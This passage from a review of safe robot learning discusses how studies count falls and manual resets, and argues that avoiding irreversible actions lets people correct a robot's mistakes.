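Ha and colleagues are among the few who report both manual resets and falls. Their real robot learned to walk on flat ground with no manual resets in two of three runs and two in the third. It could still fall, but a hand-designed controller stood it up again, which took more than 12 seconds each time. In simulation, the robot fell about 40 times during training with a limit on how far its body could tilt and over 100 times without one. The number of manual resets therefore measures how much work the experimenters had to do, and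 a robot can still fall in a run that has none.

Daneshmand and colleagues report falls separately from how often a recovery controller has to step in. On the simulated "ant", where that controller was unreliable, they also tested two earlier methods of learning from its interventions, adapted to the same algorithm. Robots using these methods fell about 52,000 and 55,000 times, compared with 38,000 for a robot with no recovery controller, so having a way back made them less safe. On real hardware, Telrandhe and Sharma log help calls and joint movement, which is a simple way to measure labour and wear separately.

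Both counts need to be read alongside a measure of task performance, since a robot that never moves scores zero on both. Deng and colleagues similarly criticize methods that learn to reset themselves, because a robot that can be reset isn't necessarily making progress on its task.

### Why returnability is still worth having

The original argument of Kruusmaa and colleagues is still persuasive: a robot that avoids actions it cannot undo needs no list of dangers, as long as its record of the world includes the things it might damage. Krakovna and colleagues add in the 2020 paper that designers who rely on such lists must keep their systems in narrow settings, where a complete list is possible.

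Being able to return to an earlier state also lets people correct mistakes they notice late. Suppose a tidying robot moves some old jars to a high shelf, and the owner finds out the next day that one of them held medicine. The owner can ask for it back. If the robot had emptied the jars down the sink, which its rules might not have forbidden, the medicine would have been lost.

This defence does not cover harm that is over before anyone can correct it, such as the blow to the person. But many such harms involve a few measurable quantities, such as speed, contact force and temperature, which a safety filter can limit directly. Krakovna and colleagues also recommend combining penalties for side effects with methods for safe exploration, because each may prevent harms that the other misses. Neither covers a bystander's fear, which is hard to measure and which the robot can cause and still return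 home without detecting.
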